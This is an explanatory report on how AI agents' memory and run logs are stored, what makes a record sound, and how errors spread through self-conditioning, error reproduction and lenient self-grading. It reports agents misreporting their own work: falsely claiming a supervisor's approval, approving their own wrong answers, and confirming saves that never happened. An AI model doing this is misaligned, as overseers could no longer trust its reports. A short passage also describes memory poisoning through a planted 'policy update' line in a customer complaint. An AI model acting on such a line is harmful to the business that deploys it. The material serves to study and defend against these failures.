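# The integrity of AI agents' memory and logs, and how agents' self-generated data causes failures

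## What do agents remember and log, and when is a record sound?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running code or issuing a payment, and reading the results. Agents leave behind memory, which carries information from one task into later ones, and logs, which record what happened during a task. The agent, or the software around it, writes much of both. People and programs then use these records to guide the agent's next task, determine what it did, or train a new model, so a false sentence in either memory or logs can cause harm long after the task ends.

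### The model and its harness

A language model continues text. Everything it does depends on its context window, the text it receives on a given call (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The model retains none of this text after the call ends, so anything that lasts has to be kept in software outside the model. Engineers call this software the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the arrangement as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness around the model Claude, according to product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

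The harness assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls that the model requests, and reads and writes memory. It usually also writes the run log, which people keep so they can inspect the run later. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness decides where state goes and when a run may stop. When an agent "remembers" something, the model has generated some text, and the harness has saved it and later pasted it into a new prompt. An error can enter at any of these steps.

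### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that her espresso machine arrived cracked and she wants her $320 back. The harness opens a new session, and the prompt contains nothing from earlier conversations. The harness therefore searches the agent's memory for entries that resemble her message and adds the closest ones to the prompt, alongside the standing instructions and tool descriptions. One of the added entries reads "refunds up to $500 need no approval".

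The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result to the prompt. The model then outputs a refund request for $320, the payment system returns a confirmation, and the model drafts a reply to the customer. At every step the harness adds a line to the run log. The sequence of actions and observations from this attempt is a trajectory. Before the session closes, the agent stores something new, perhaps the whole trajectory or only a note such as "cracked on arrival: refund without a return". Either would be a memory entry, an item that stays available to later tasks.

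Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the policy π, in practice the prompted model, chooses an action a based on the current input x, what the reading function R retrieves from the memory M, and the active goals g. The function U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward-like signal r. According to Du, in a well-designed system U not only appends entries but also summarises them, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

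### Four places where state lives

The symbol M simplifies how an agent stores and moves information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes four stores. The working context is the prompt and the computation the model's server has cached for it. Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds entries across runs. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the shop's order database and payment system. The harness moves information between these stores in eight ways.

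| Transfer | What moves | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Environment to working context | The order lookup returns a delivery date |
| Context assembly | Instructions, tool descriptions and memory entries to working context | The $500 entry enters the prompt |
| Compaction | Older turns to session history, with a summary or placeholder in their place | A long complaint shrinks to two sentences |
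| Memory write | Working context or session history to persistent memory | The agent stores its note on cracked machines |
| Consolidation | Several entries into fewer, rewritten ones | Five notes about refunds become one rule |
| Action | A tool call from the working context to the environment | The payment system sends $320 |
| Rollback | An earlier state back into the stores | The harness undoes a half-finished order change |
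| Delegation | A task and some state to a second agent | A sub-agent checks the courier's records |

A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose content in a rewrite, or restore only part of an earlier state. If the harness undoes the order change but leaves the aborted steps in the session history, the agent may later read them as things that happened. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write an audit record at every transfer. They put those records outside all four stores because the agent can change its environment and its memory, and a rollback cuts the session history short.

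Commercial systems use slightly different categories. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents and defines the session as an append-only log of everything that happened. The log sits outside both the harness, which writes events to it during the run, and the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log also lets the model reread earlier parts of the run that compaction has removed from its context, which would otherwise be permanently lost.

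### Trajectories and lessons

Researchers often sort agent memory by analogy with human memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes working memory as what the agent currently handles, episodic memory as what happened, semantic memory as what it knows, and procedural memory as how to act. Within this scheme, the distinction between stored trajectories and lessons matters most for the soundness of records.

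A stored trajectory records the details of one attempt. A lesson is a rule, summary or skill that a model infers from trajectories. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives workflows, insights and reasoning strategies as examples. In an example from Du, a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent turns these corrections into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

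Suppose the refund entry arose the same way. In spring the agent paid refunds of $90, $310 and $480, nobody stopped it, and the model wrote down a rule. All three trajectories may be accurate, but the rule adds two claims that none of them contains. It covers every refund up to $500, including kinds the agent has never handled, and it treats the lack of an objection as permission. Du calls the step from episodes to general knowledge fragile and hard to validate, which seems right, because the evidence for the rule is no longer stored with it. Designers still have good reason to want lessons, which are short enough to fit easily into a prompt and apply to cases that resemble no single earlier one.

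Claude Code already works this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model can write notes for itself about the user's preferences and corrections and about ongoing work, and the harness loads an index of these notes at the start of each session. A separate service handles consolidation, which means merging and rewriting memory entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that memory stores gather "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" over many sessions. A "dream" reads an existing store together with 1 to 100 past transcripts and writes a reorganised store. By default it leaves the old store unchanged, so that a person can compare the two and discard the new one, but Anthropic also offers a setting that writes the result into the original.

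### Memory as guidance, logs as evidence

Memory changes an agent's behaviour only through the prompt. In Claude Code, the model reads the notes as context, but the harness does not enforce them. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic directs users to a separate mechanism that runs outside the model. Similarly, a false permission such as the $500 entry leads to a wrong payment only if the model follows it and the payment system accepts refunds without an approval code.

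A run log serves a different purpose from memory. If it holds every model call, tool call and result, people can use it to reconstruct the whole run, an advantage that Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* claims for the session log of its hosted agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns logging to the harness. Shah and Kathrotia likewise argue that ordinary code should write the record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

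Logs and memory need different standards. If an agent falsely tells a customer that a supervisor approved her refund, an accurate log includes that statement because the agent made it. Copying the statement into memory as a fact would be an error. Age also affects logs and memory differently. A two-year-old log of a refund is still good evidence of that refund, but a rule about refunds stored in memory may no longer apply after two years.

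In practice, agents' logs feed into their memory. OpenAI's *Memories* describes one setting in its coding agent Codex that controls whether past conversations may feed new memories, and another that controls whether existing memories enter future sessions. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can outlast the only transcript that would show where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia ask that the transcript passages that fed a memory be kept as long as the memory itself.

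### Five properties of a sound record

Some defects in a record are hard to tell apart. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, distinguish storing a fabrication as truth from holding information that is factually correct but outdated. Shah and Kathrotia want an auditor to establish where content came from and whether it stayed intact when rewritten. A sound record is true when written, unaltered since, complete, correctly labelled with its source, and still applicable. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other four hold. The refund entry can illustrate each case if we assume that the agent took the rule from the shop's refund handbook on 3 March and labelled it accordingly.

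Suppose the limit in the handbook was $50 and the agent misread it. The entry was not true when written, but it has no other fault. Nobody has edited it, it omits no part of the rule, it names the right source, and the shop has not changed its policy.

Suppose instead that the agent correctly stored $50, but a later clean-up of the memory changed it to $500. A hash chain is a log in which each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. It could expose this change, but not the misreading in the previous case, where the false figure was the one originally stored.

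Incompleteness is harder to notice, because everything in an incomplete record can be true. Suppose refunds up to $500 need no approval, but the agent must see a photo of the damage before it pays. If the agent stores only the first half of that rule, the entry is accurate, but the agent will still pay people who never sent a photo. For a log or a whole memory store, completeness also means that no relevant record is missing. Twenty accurate trajectories of smooth refunds give a false picture if the store is missing the five that a supervisor reversed.

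A record's source label can be wrong even when its content is right. Suppose a customer mentions in an email that refunds up to $500 need no approval, which happens to be the shop's policy, and the agent files the sentence under "refund handbook". This does no immediate damage, but the entry now counts as a company rule when it rests only on a customer's remark. If the customer turns out to be a fraudster, a search for everything that came from her will miss it. A record's provenance is the information on where it came from, who wrote it and what it was derived from. Shah and Kathrotia use the term "authority collapse" for a related loss, in which consolidation keeps a claim but drops the limits its source set on how the agent may use it.

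Finally, the entry can be true, untouched, complete and well labelled but no longer apply, as happens when the shop lowers its limit to $200 in June. A record is still applicable if nothing has changed since it was written that would make it misleading in the current case. Claude Code stamps its memory files with the time of the last write, which helps a reader judge how old a note is but doesn't show whether the policy has changed.

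### Three causes of corruption

Unsound records most commonly come from the agent's own errors. The agent misreads a handbook, treats a lucky result as proof that a method works, or takes silence as permission, and then records the mistake as confidently as everything else.

Rewriting can spoil a sound record through a series of small, unintended changes. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". One summary changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. Repeated summarising can also drop important information. Du imagines an agent that is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction is still there after one round of summarising but gone by the third because, despite its importance, it came up only once.

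Attackers are the remaining cause. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later tasks. If the agent saves what it reads, the attacker needs no access to the shop's computers. A complaint containing the line "policy update: refunds up to $500 need no approval" may be enough. The causes also combine, as when an attacker plants that line and a later summary omits that it came from a customer.

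A record can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake in writing it or tampered with it. When the shop lowers its limit in June, the March entry becomes a bad guide.

### The basic feedback loop

In Du's equations the memory M appears among the inputs that produce the action, and the action appears among the inputs that produce the next M. Records shape behaviour, and behaviour supplies the material for new records:

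memory entry → prompt → action → result → trajectory and run log → new or rewritten memory entry → next prompt

Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory store for many steps. Lam and colleagues contrast this with an agent that only looks up documents in a fixed collection, where an error affects only a single retrieval.

In the earlier example, the agent misread the handbook's $50 refund limit as $500. It later retrieves the $500 entry and refunds $430 without asking anyone. The payment system confirms the refund, the customer says thank you, and the harness stores a trajectory in which a large refund went through without approval. Every event in that trajectory happened. To a model that consolidates the memory a month later, the trajectory looks like independent support for the $500 rule, although the rule caused the refund. Twenty such refunds would look like more support without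 adding any evidence about the shop's policy.

The loop can also correct the mistake if something outside the loop exposes it. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50 that lacks an approval code, the rejection enters the prompt as an observation and gives the agent a reason to revise the entry. A supervisor who reverses the $430 payment gives the agent the same chance, but only if information about the reversal reaches the agent's memory.

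## Why do agents repeat their own stored mistakes?

In the refund example, the false $500 rule did damage because the harness kept adding it to the prompt and the model kept acting on it. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes. This happens within a single long run, even without a memory store. A memory store can carry the mistakes into later runs that would otherwise have started without them.

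### Self-conditioning within one run

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a bookkeeping task that required no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

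Long tasks would be hard even if a model's error rate never changed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of t steps is flawless with probability pᵗ. The length H at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s is then

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error, if its accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step falls as the run goes on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

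The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. At the same history length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. In this second effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning, a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too got worse as the error rate rose.

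The researchers attribute this repetition to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of its context. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. If the examples are its own wrong answers, more wrong answers are a likely continuation.

Because most agents' work is very different from adding numbers, Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which an agent repeated an earlier mistake until the task failed. They estimate that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-only world) resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers inferred causes from descriptions of the failures and did not vary the agents' histories.

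### Reasoning helps, but only partly

In the bookkeeping task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The working text they generated before answering did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to recheck their previous total was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this method suits a running total better than a support case, where the model may need an order number from twenty turns earlier.

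Tests in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) make the cure look less complete. They covered 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The models received one or two wrong draft solutions in the prompt, with instructions to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. The open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5% on a set of 2024 competition problems after seeing one wrong draft. Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from a 2025 competition and showed no loss on another set. These sets held only 10 to 21 problems each, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

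Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and a program can compare the tree structures of different solutions. After seeing a wrong draft, models could reject its answer and still reuse part of its reasoning, as their solutions were closer in structure to the draft than those they produced without it.

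The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks required the models to read different things. A reasoning model can ignore its old totals and add up the numbers again, whereas Cheng and colleagues made models examine the failed drafts. Agents usually have to read their own history to know what they have already done, so their situation is closer to the one Cheng and colleagues tested.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested conversations in which nobody points out the mistake. They inserted a wrong answer, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked for a solution. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In small open models, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Training can at least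 weaken this tendency. Small models trained on conversations seeded with artificial errors did 43–60% better under bad contexts than models given the same kind of training without those errors.

### Why a cleaner history can make things worse

Removing mistakes from the history to stop an agent from repeating them can backfire when the agent acts on the world, because editing the history does not undo what the agent did.

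Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent uses tools to fill in the hidden slots of a grid such as a weekly meal plan. They froze 319 runs in which the agent had saved a wrong value, edited only the history, and let gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue from there. They measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrongly filled slots ended up correct.

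A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value originally, and the share fell from 50% to 44%. Both edits showed the model the correct value, so a simple tendency to copy what it sees cannot explain why only the note raised the share. The rewritten history may have made it look as if there was nothing left to fix. But the edits also differed in other ways, because the note was a user message and the rewritten history presented the correction as the agent's own action.

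A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and varied the state of the apps as well as the history. The researchers paused a task just after the agent had written to a database. They either kept the write or undid it, then showed the next model a receipt that reported success or failure. When the write had been undone, a receipt that falsely reported success lowered the success rate on the whole task from 45% to 28%. When the write had been kept, a receipt that correctly reported success raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

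Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatch deliberately in AppWorld, but it also arose on its own in AgentCE-Bench. Of the 1,074 runs that the agent declared finished, 393 ended with a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as saved. A history that includes the mistake and labels it as a mistake is therefore a better basis for the next step than a cleaner history that no longer matches the state of the environment.

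### Experience-following across runs

Nam and colleagues describe a familiar problem in which a coding assistant keeps proposing the same broken fix until the user opens a new session, where it finds one that works. Opening a new session may not help an agent with memory, because the harness can bring the old attempt into that session.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what happens in that situation. They used three agents that store past tasks together with their outputs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples:

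- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It worked through 2,392 tasks and retrieved four examples for each.
- AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It handled 2,000 cases and retrieved one example for each. A prediction succeeded if its average distance from the correct path stayed below a set limit.
- The CIC-IoT agent identifies types of attack in network traffic. It handled 1,200 cases and retrieved three examples for each.

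Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. Their evidence is largely running averages of input and output similarity, which can rise together as the memory grows. Alone, these averages are fairly weak evidence that the stored example caused the agent's answer.

The researchers also compared four rules for adding entries. The first kept the initial memory fixed, and the second stored everything the agent did. The third used a coarse filter, with a language model judging whether each result was good enough to keep. The fourth used a strict filter, which compared each result with the correct answer and so stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows each agent's success rate, with the final number of memory entries in brackets.

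| Storage rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Coarse model filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, while the CIC-IoT agent did almost equally well either way. AgentDriver's two filters left memories of nearly equal size, but success differed by 14 percentage points, so the result depended on which entries the agent kept. AgentDriver did worse with the coarse filter than with its original 180 examples, although the same kind of filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy. The strict filter shows what good selection could achieve, but it relies on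 correct answers that an agent usually doesn't have in real use.

### Error propagation and misaligned replay

To test whether mistakes in memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases, but replaced the agent's predicted path in each case with the correct one. Performance improved immediately under every storage rule. Under the store-everything rule and the coarse filter, the corrected version's lead grew as the run continued. Under the strict filter, the ordinary version gradually caught up and slightly overtook the corrected one after roughly 2,000 cases.

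This comparison is much stronger evidence than the similarity curves because only the correctness of the examples changed. The gap widens through what the researchers call error propagation, in which the agent copies a mistake from a retrieved entry, the harness stores the new result, and a later task retrieves that result.

A correct entry can also be a poor example. Suppose the support agent once refunded a customer whose machine arrived cracked, and another customer now writes that she dropped hers and it cracked. The messages look alike but call for different answers. Xiong and colleagues found such entries, which closely resembled new tasks but led to outputs unlike the stored ones, and they call the problem misaligned experience replay.

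One remedy was to delete an entry if the agent had used it several times and the average result was poor. With the strict evaluator, this raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65% and the CIC-IoT agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. The deleted entries tended to have similar inputs and dissimilar outputs, which supports the explanation without proving it. With a coarse evaluator, the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, apparently because useful entries were deleted as well.

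Most of these experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the AgentDriver tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw similar trends. They tested fixed memory, the strict filter and deletion, but not the rule of storing everything. The study is therefore most useful as the origin of the idea, and its results provide little evidence of how badly storing everything would hurt a current model.

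### Error reproduction

Xiong and colleagues studied stored trajectories and outputs. Many agents also store lessons, and mistakes can persist through those too. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

Suppose a supervisor discovers the refund agent's false $500 rule and deletes it. Memory still contains the trajectory of the $430 refund that the rule caused. When a model next looks through past cases for useful rules, it finds a large refund that went through smoothly and writes a new lesson, "process large refunds directly". A search for the deleted rule's wording would miss this lesson, but the agent will make the same mistake.

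Error propagation means that an existing entry misleads the agent. In error reproduction, the agent's misguided behaviour becomes the evidence for a new false lesson. Wang and colleagues break one round of the process into three probabilities:

P(a faulty lesson descended from another enters memory) = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model drawing the lesson reads at least one trajectory from a run that had a faulty lesson in its prompt. α is the chance that the new lesson is also faulty, given such a trajectory, and η is the chance that the system then stores it. If the three were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one attempt in ten would add a faulty descendant. A designer can make q zero by excluding affected trajectories, or make η zero by rejecting every faulty lesson. All three values can change from one round to the next, so the formula does not imply that errors must multiply.

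### Anti-Persistence

Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a method that stores trajectories (each task with the agent's actions and the outcome) but not the lessons drawn from them. When a new task arrives, a selector chooses one of four ways to use similar past cases. It can show the agent the records directly, or have a model extract action patterns from successes, a broader strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. The harness discards this guidance after the task.

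The selector learns from a separate log of which mode the agent used on each task and how well it worked. It looks up as many as ten similar tasks and gives each mode μ a score:

score(μ) = r(μ) + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is the number that used mode μ. The reward r(μ) is that mode's average result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, minus 0.05 whenever writing the guidance needed an extra model call. The average gives more weight to tasks that are more similar or more recent. The second term favours modes that have rarely been used. Suppose ten equally weighted tasks include two that used warnings, both of which succeeded, and four that used action patterns, two of which succeeded. Warnings score about 1.49 and action patterns about 0.83, so the selector favours warnings.

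The experiments used ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science tasks in a text-only world. In each of ten rounds, the agent worked through 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They used three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it, and averaged the results over three repetitions. The comparison included ReAct, an agent that keeps no memory between tasks, and Reflexion, an earlier method that stores written reflections. The table shows success rates in per cent after the tenth round.

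| Model and benchmark | ReAct | Reflexion | Trajectories only | Lessons only | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
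| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, it lost narrowly to Reflexion on ALFWorld and to the combined memory on ScienceWorld. Its average success rate was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for trajectories alone and 49.0% for lessons alone. Adding stored lessons to stored trajectories lowered success in seven settings. The worst case was Llama on ScienceWorld, where the combined memory did worse than no memory. The agent averaged only 1.15 model calls per task there, which suggests that it often stopped almost immediately. Whatever the cause, this looks different from an agent following a bad rule.

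A memory of mixed quality can be better than an empty one and still worse than a small, correct one. This may explain why the results of Wang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Xiong and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that storing every trajectory beat ReAct in all nine settings, but ReAct had no stored examples, while Xiong and colleagues' AgentDriver baseline already had 180 correct ones. Wang and colleagues also kept the outcome with each trajectory and used newer models.

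### How strong is the evidence for reproduction?

Two versions of Anti-Persistence were compared, one that discarded its guidance after each task and one that kept it for later retrieval. Discarding was better in all four settings tested. On ALFWorld, Llama scored 54.7% when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was kept, while Qwen scored 96.0% and 92.7%. This is good evidence that keeping lessons hurt these agents, but it doesn't show how, because a bad lesson can do all its damage by being reused directly, without leading to another bad lesson.

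To test whether bad lessons lead to more bad lessons, Wang and colleagues traced which lessons were in the prompt when the agent produced each trajectory, and which new lessons came from that trajectory. They flagged a lesson if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, again with Llama on ALFWorld.

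This evidence shows only an association, and Wang and colleagues say it cannot establish that one faulty lesson caused another. Some lessons may be flagged because the harness retrieves them for difficult tasks, and lessons that come from those tasks would then tend to be flagged too. A lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify for a label, so many labels could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of lessons in each group, and they had not checked the totals against the underlying event logs. A convincing test would plant a known false lesson, delete it after some rounds, and compare how often it returned with how often it arose in runs where it was never planted.

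Two smaller experiments complicate the case against lessons. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of useful and deliberately wrong skills for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the wrong ones. Good lessons therefore helped, while bad ones reduced the number of successes by about one task. In the second, GPT-5.5 screened new lessons in WebShop before they were stored. Screening raised the success rate of a lesson-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson that passes screening can still be worse guidance than one written for the current task.

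Anti-Persistence also leaves one way for errors to carry over between tasks. Temporary guidance can cause a bad action, the harness stores the resulting trajectory, and guidance for a later task may come from that trajectory. The method limits this risk by recording whether each attempt succeeded, which the benchmark determined in these experiments. A deployed agent often has to grade itself, and if it grades too generously, it would record failed attempts as successes and later guidance would be based on them.

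## Can an agent judge which of its experiences to keep?

A deployed support agent has no answer key like the one a benchmark provides. The shop may discover weeks later that a $430 refund broke its policy, or may never find out. The harness still has to decide at the end of the session whether to store the attempt and whether to label it a success.

Many designs let a language model decide which experiences to keep. A self-grade is the score an agent, or a closely related model, gives the agent's own result when no correct answer is available. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory built on such grades. After each task, a model reads the request and the trajectory and labels the outcome a success or a failure. A model then draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and the harness stores these lessons for similar tasks.

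### Leniency and sensitivity

Two probabilities describe how well a grader sorts results. Leniency, L, is the probability that it marks a wrong result as correct. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that it marks a right result as correct. A grader that approves everything has a sensitivity of 1 but also a leniency of 1, so its approval carries no information. Bayes' rule shows how the ratio of the two determines the quality of the approved results:

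odds that an approved result is wrong = odds that any result is wrong × L / s

Suppose a third of an agent's results are wrong, so the odds that a result is wrong are 1 to 2. A grader that approves 30% of the wrong results (L = 0.3) and 90% of the correct ones (s = 0.9) lowers those odds to 1 to 6, so one approved result in seven is wrong. If the grader approves wrong and correct results at the same rate (L = s), a third of the approved results are still wrong.

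*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models approved their own wrong answers to factual questions. Each model graded its answers without seeing the correct ones, which the researchers consulted only afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. Self-grading therefore let many errors through in models from two companies, but the figures can't be used to rank the models because the researchers did not judge correctness the same way for all three.

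A single model's leniency may also vary a lot. In another test in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had approved 144 of its own 300 answers, but only 15 of those 144 were right. It therefore approved 129 of at most 285 wrong answers, or at least 45%. Asadolahi and colleagues do not explain why this is so much higher than 31%.

Leniency was even higher when an agent wrote database queries. The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones, so L / s was 0.84. Its approval was very weak evidence that a query was right, since 42% of the queries it approved were wrong, compared with about 46% of all its queries.

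### How a high grade gives a wrong entry more influence

A high grade can give a memory entry more influence on later tasks, either because the harness retrieves the entry more often or because it shows the grade to the model, which then relies more on the entry. Asadolahi and colleagues use the term "Echo Gap" for a memory in which wrong entries have inflated grades and those with the most inflated grades have the most influence.

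Suppose an agent retrieves an entry with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the entry's grade, from 0 to 1, and a smaller T favours high grades more strongly. If T is 0.5 and the memory holds 80 right entries graded 1 and 20 wrong entries graded 0, the wrong entries account for about 3% of retrievals. If the grader gives the wrong entries a 1 as well, their share rises to 20%. In general, raising the grade of wrong entries from 0 to b multiplies their share by at most e^(b/T), which is about 7.4 when b is 1 and T is 0.5.

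If the harness retrieves entries by similarity alone, a false grade does not change how often an entry is retrieved. It can still do harm, because a model may imitate a wrong answer more readily when it is labelled "correct" than when it is labelled "wrong". In the factual memories, Asadolahi and colleagues found that wrong entries with more inflated grades were also reused more, but this is almost inevitable when retrieval ranks entries by grade. A test on an agent is needed to show whether models rely more on highly graded entries.

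### A model of the feedback

For that test, the researchers used BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that a system must answer by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts and their grades, made a plan, wrote a query and graded it. The harness stored every attempt. A stored attempt counted as trusted if the agent had graded it as correct.

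Let p be the share of trusted memory that is wrong. In the model by Asadolahi and colleagues, the agent's error rate rises with p:

e(p) = e₀ + kp

Here e₀ is the error rate when the retrieved memory is clean, and k measures how strongly wrong memory raises the error rate. A fraction e of new results is wrong, and the grader approves a fraction L of those, so e·L of all new results become wrong trusted entries. Similarly, (1 − e)·s become right trusted entries. The wrong share of newly trusted entries is therefore

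q = e·L / (e·L + (1 − e)·s)

To estimate k, the researchers compared the share of the four retrieved entries that were trusted but wrong with the agent's error rate on the new question. The error rate was 32% when this share was zero and increased as the share grew. A straight line fitted to the data had a slope of about 0.38. This gives e₀ = 0.32 and k = 0.38, alongside L = 0.76 and s = 0.90.

With clean memory, the agent gets 320 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The grader approves about 243 of those wrong results and 612 of the 680 right ones, so 28% of the new trusted entries are wrong. If the agent then works from a memory of that quality, its error rate rises to 0.32 + 0.38 × 0.28, or about 43%, and 39% of the next trusted entries are wrong. Repeating the calculation gives the figures below. The right-hand columns show the results for a hypothetical grader with a leniency of 0.31 (the rate for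 Claude Haiku 4.5 on factual questions) and all other values unchanged.

| Round | Error rate, L = 0.76 | Wrong share of new trusted entries | Error rate, L = 0.31 | Wrong share of new trusted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean memory) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
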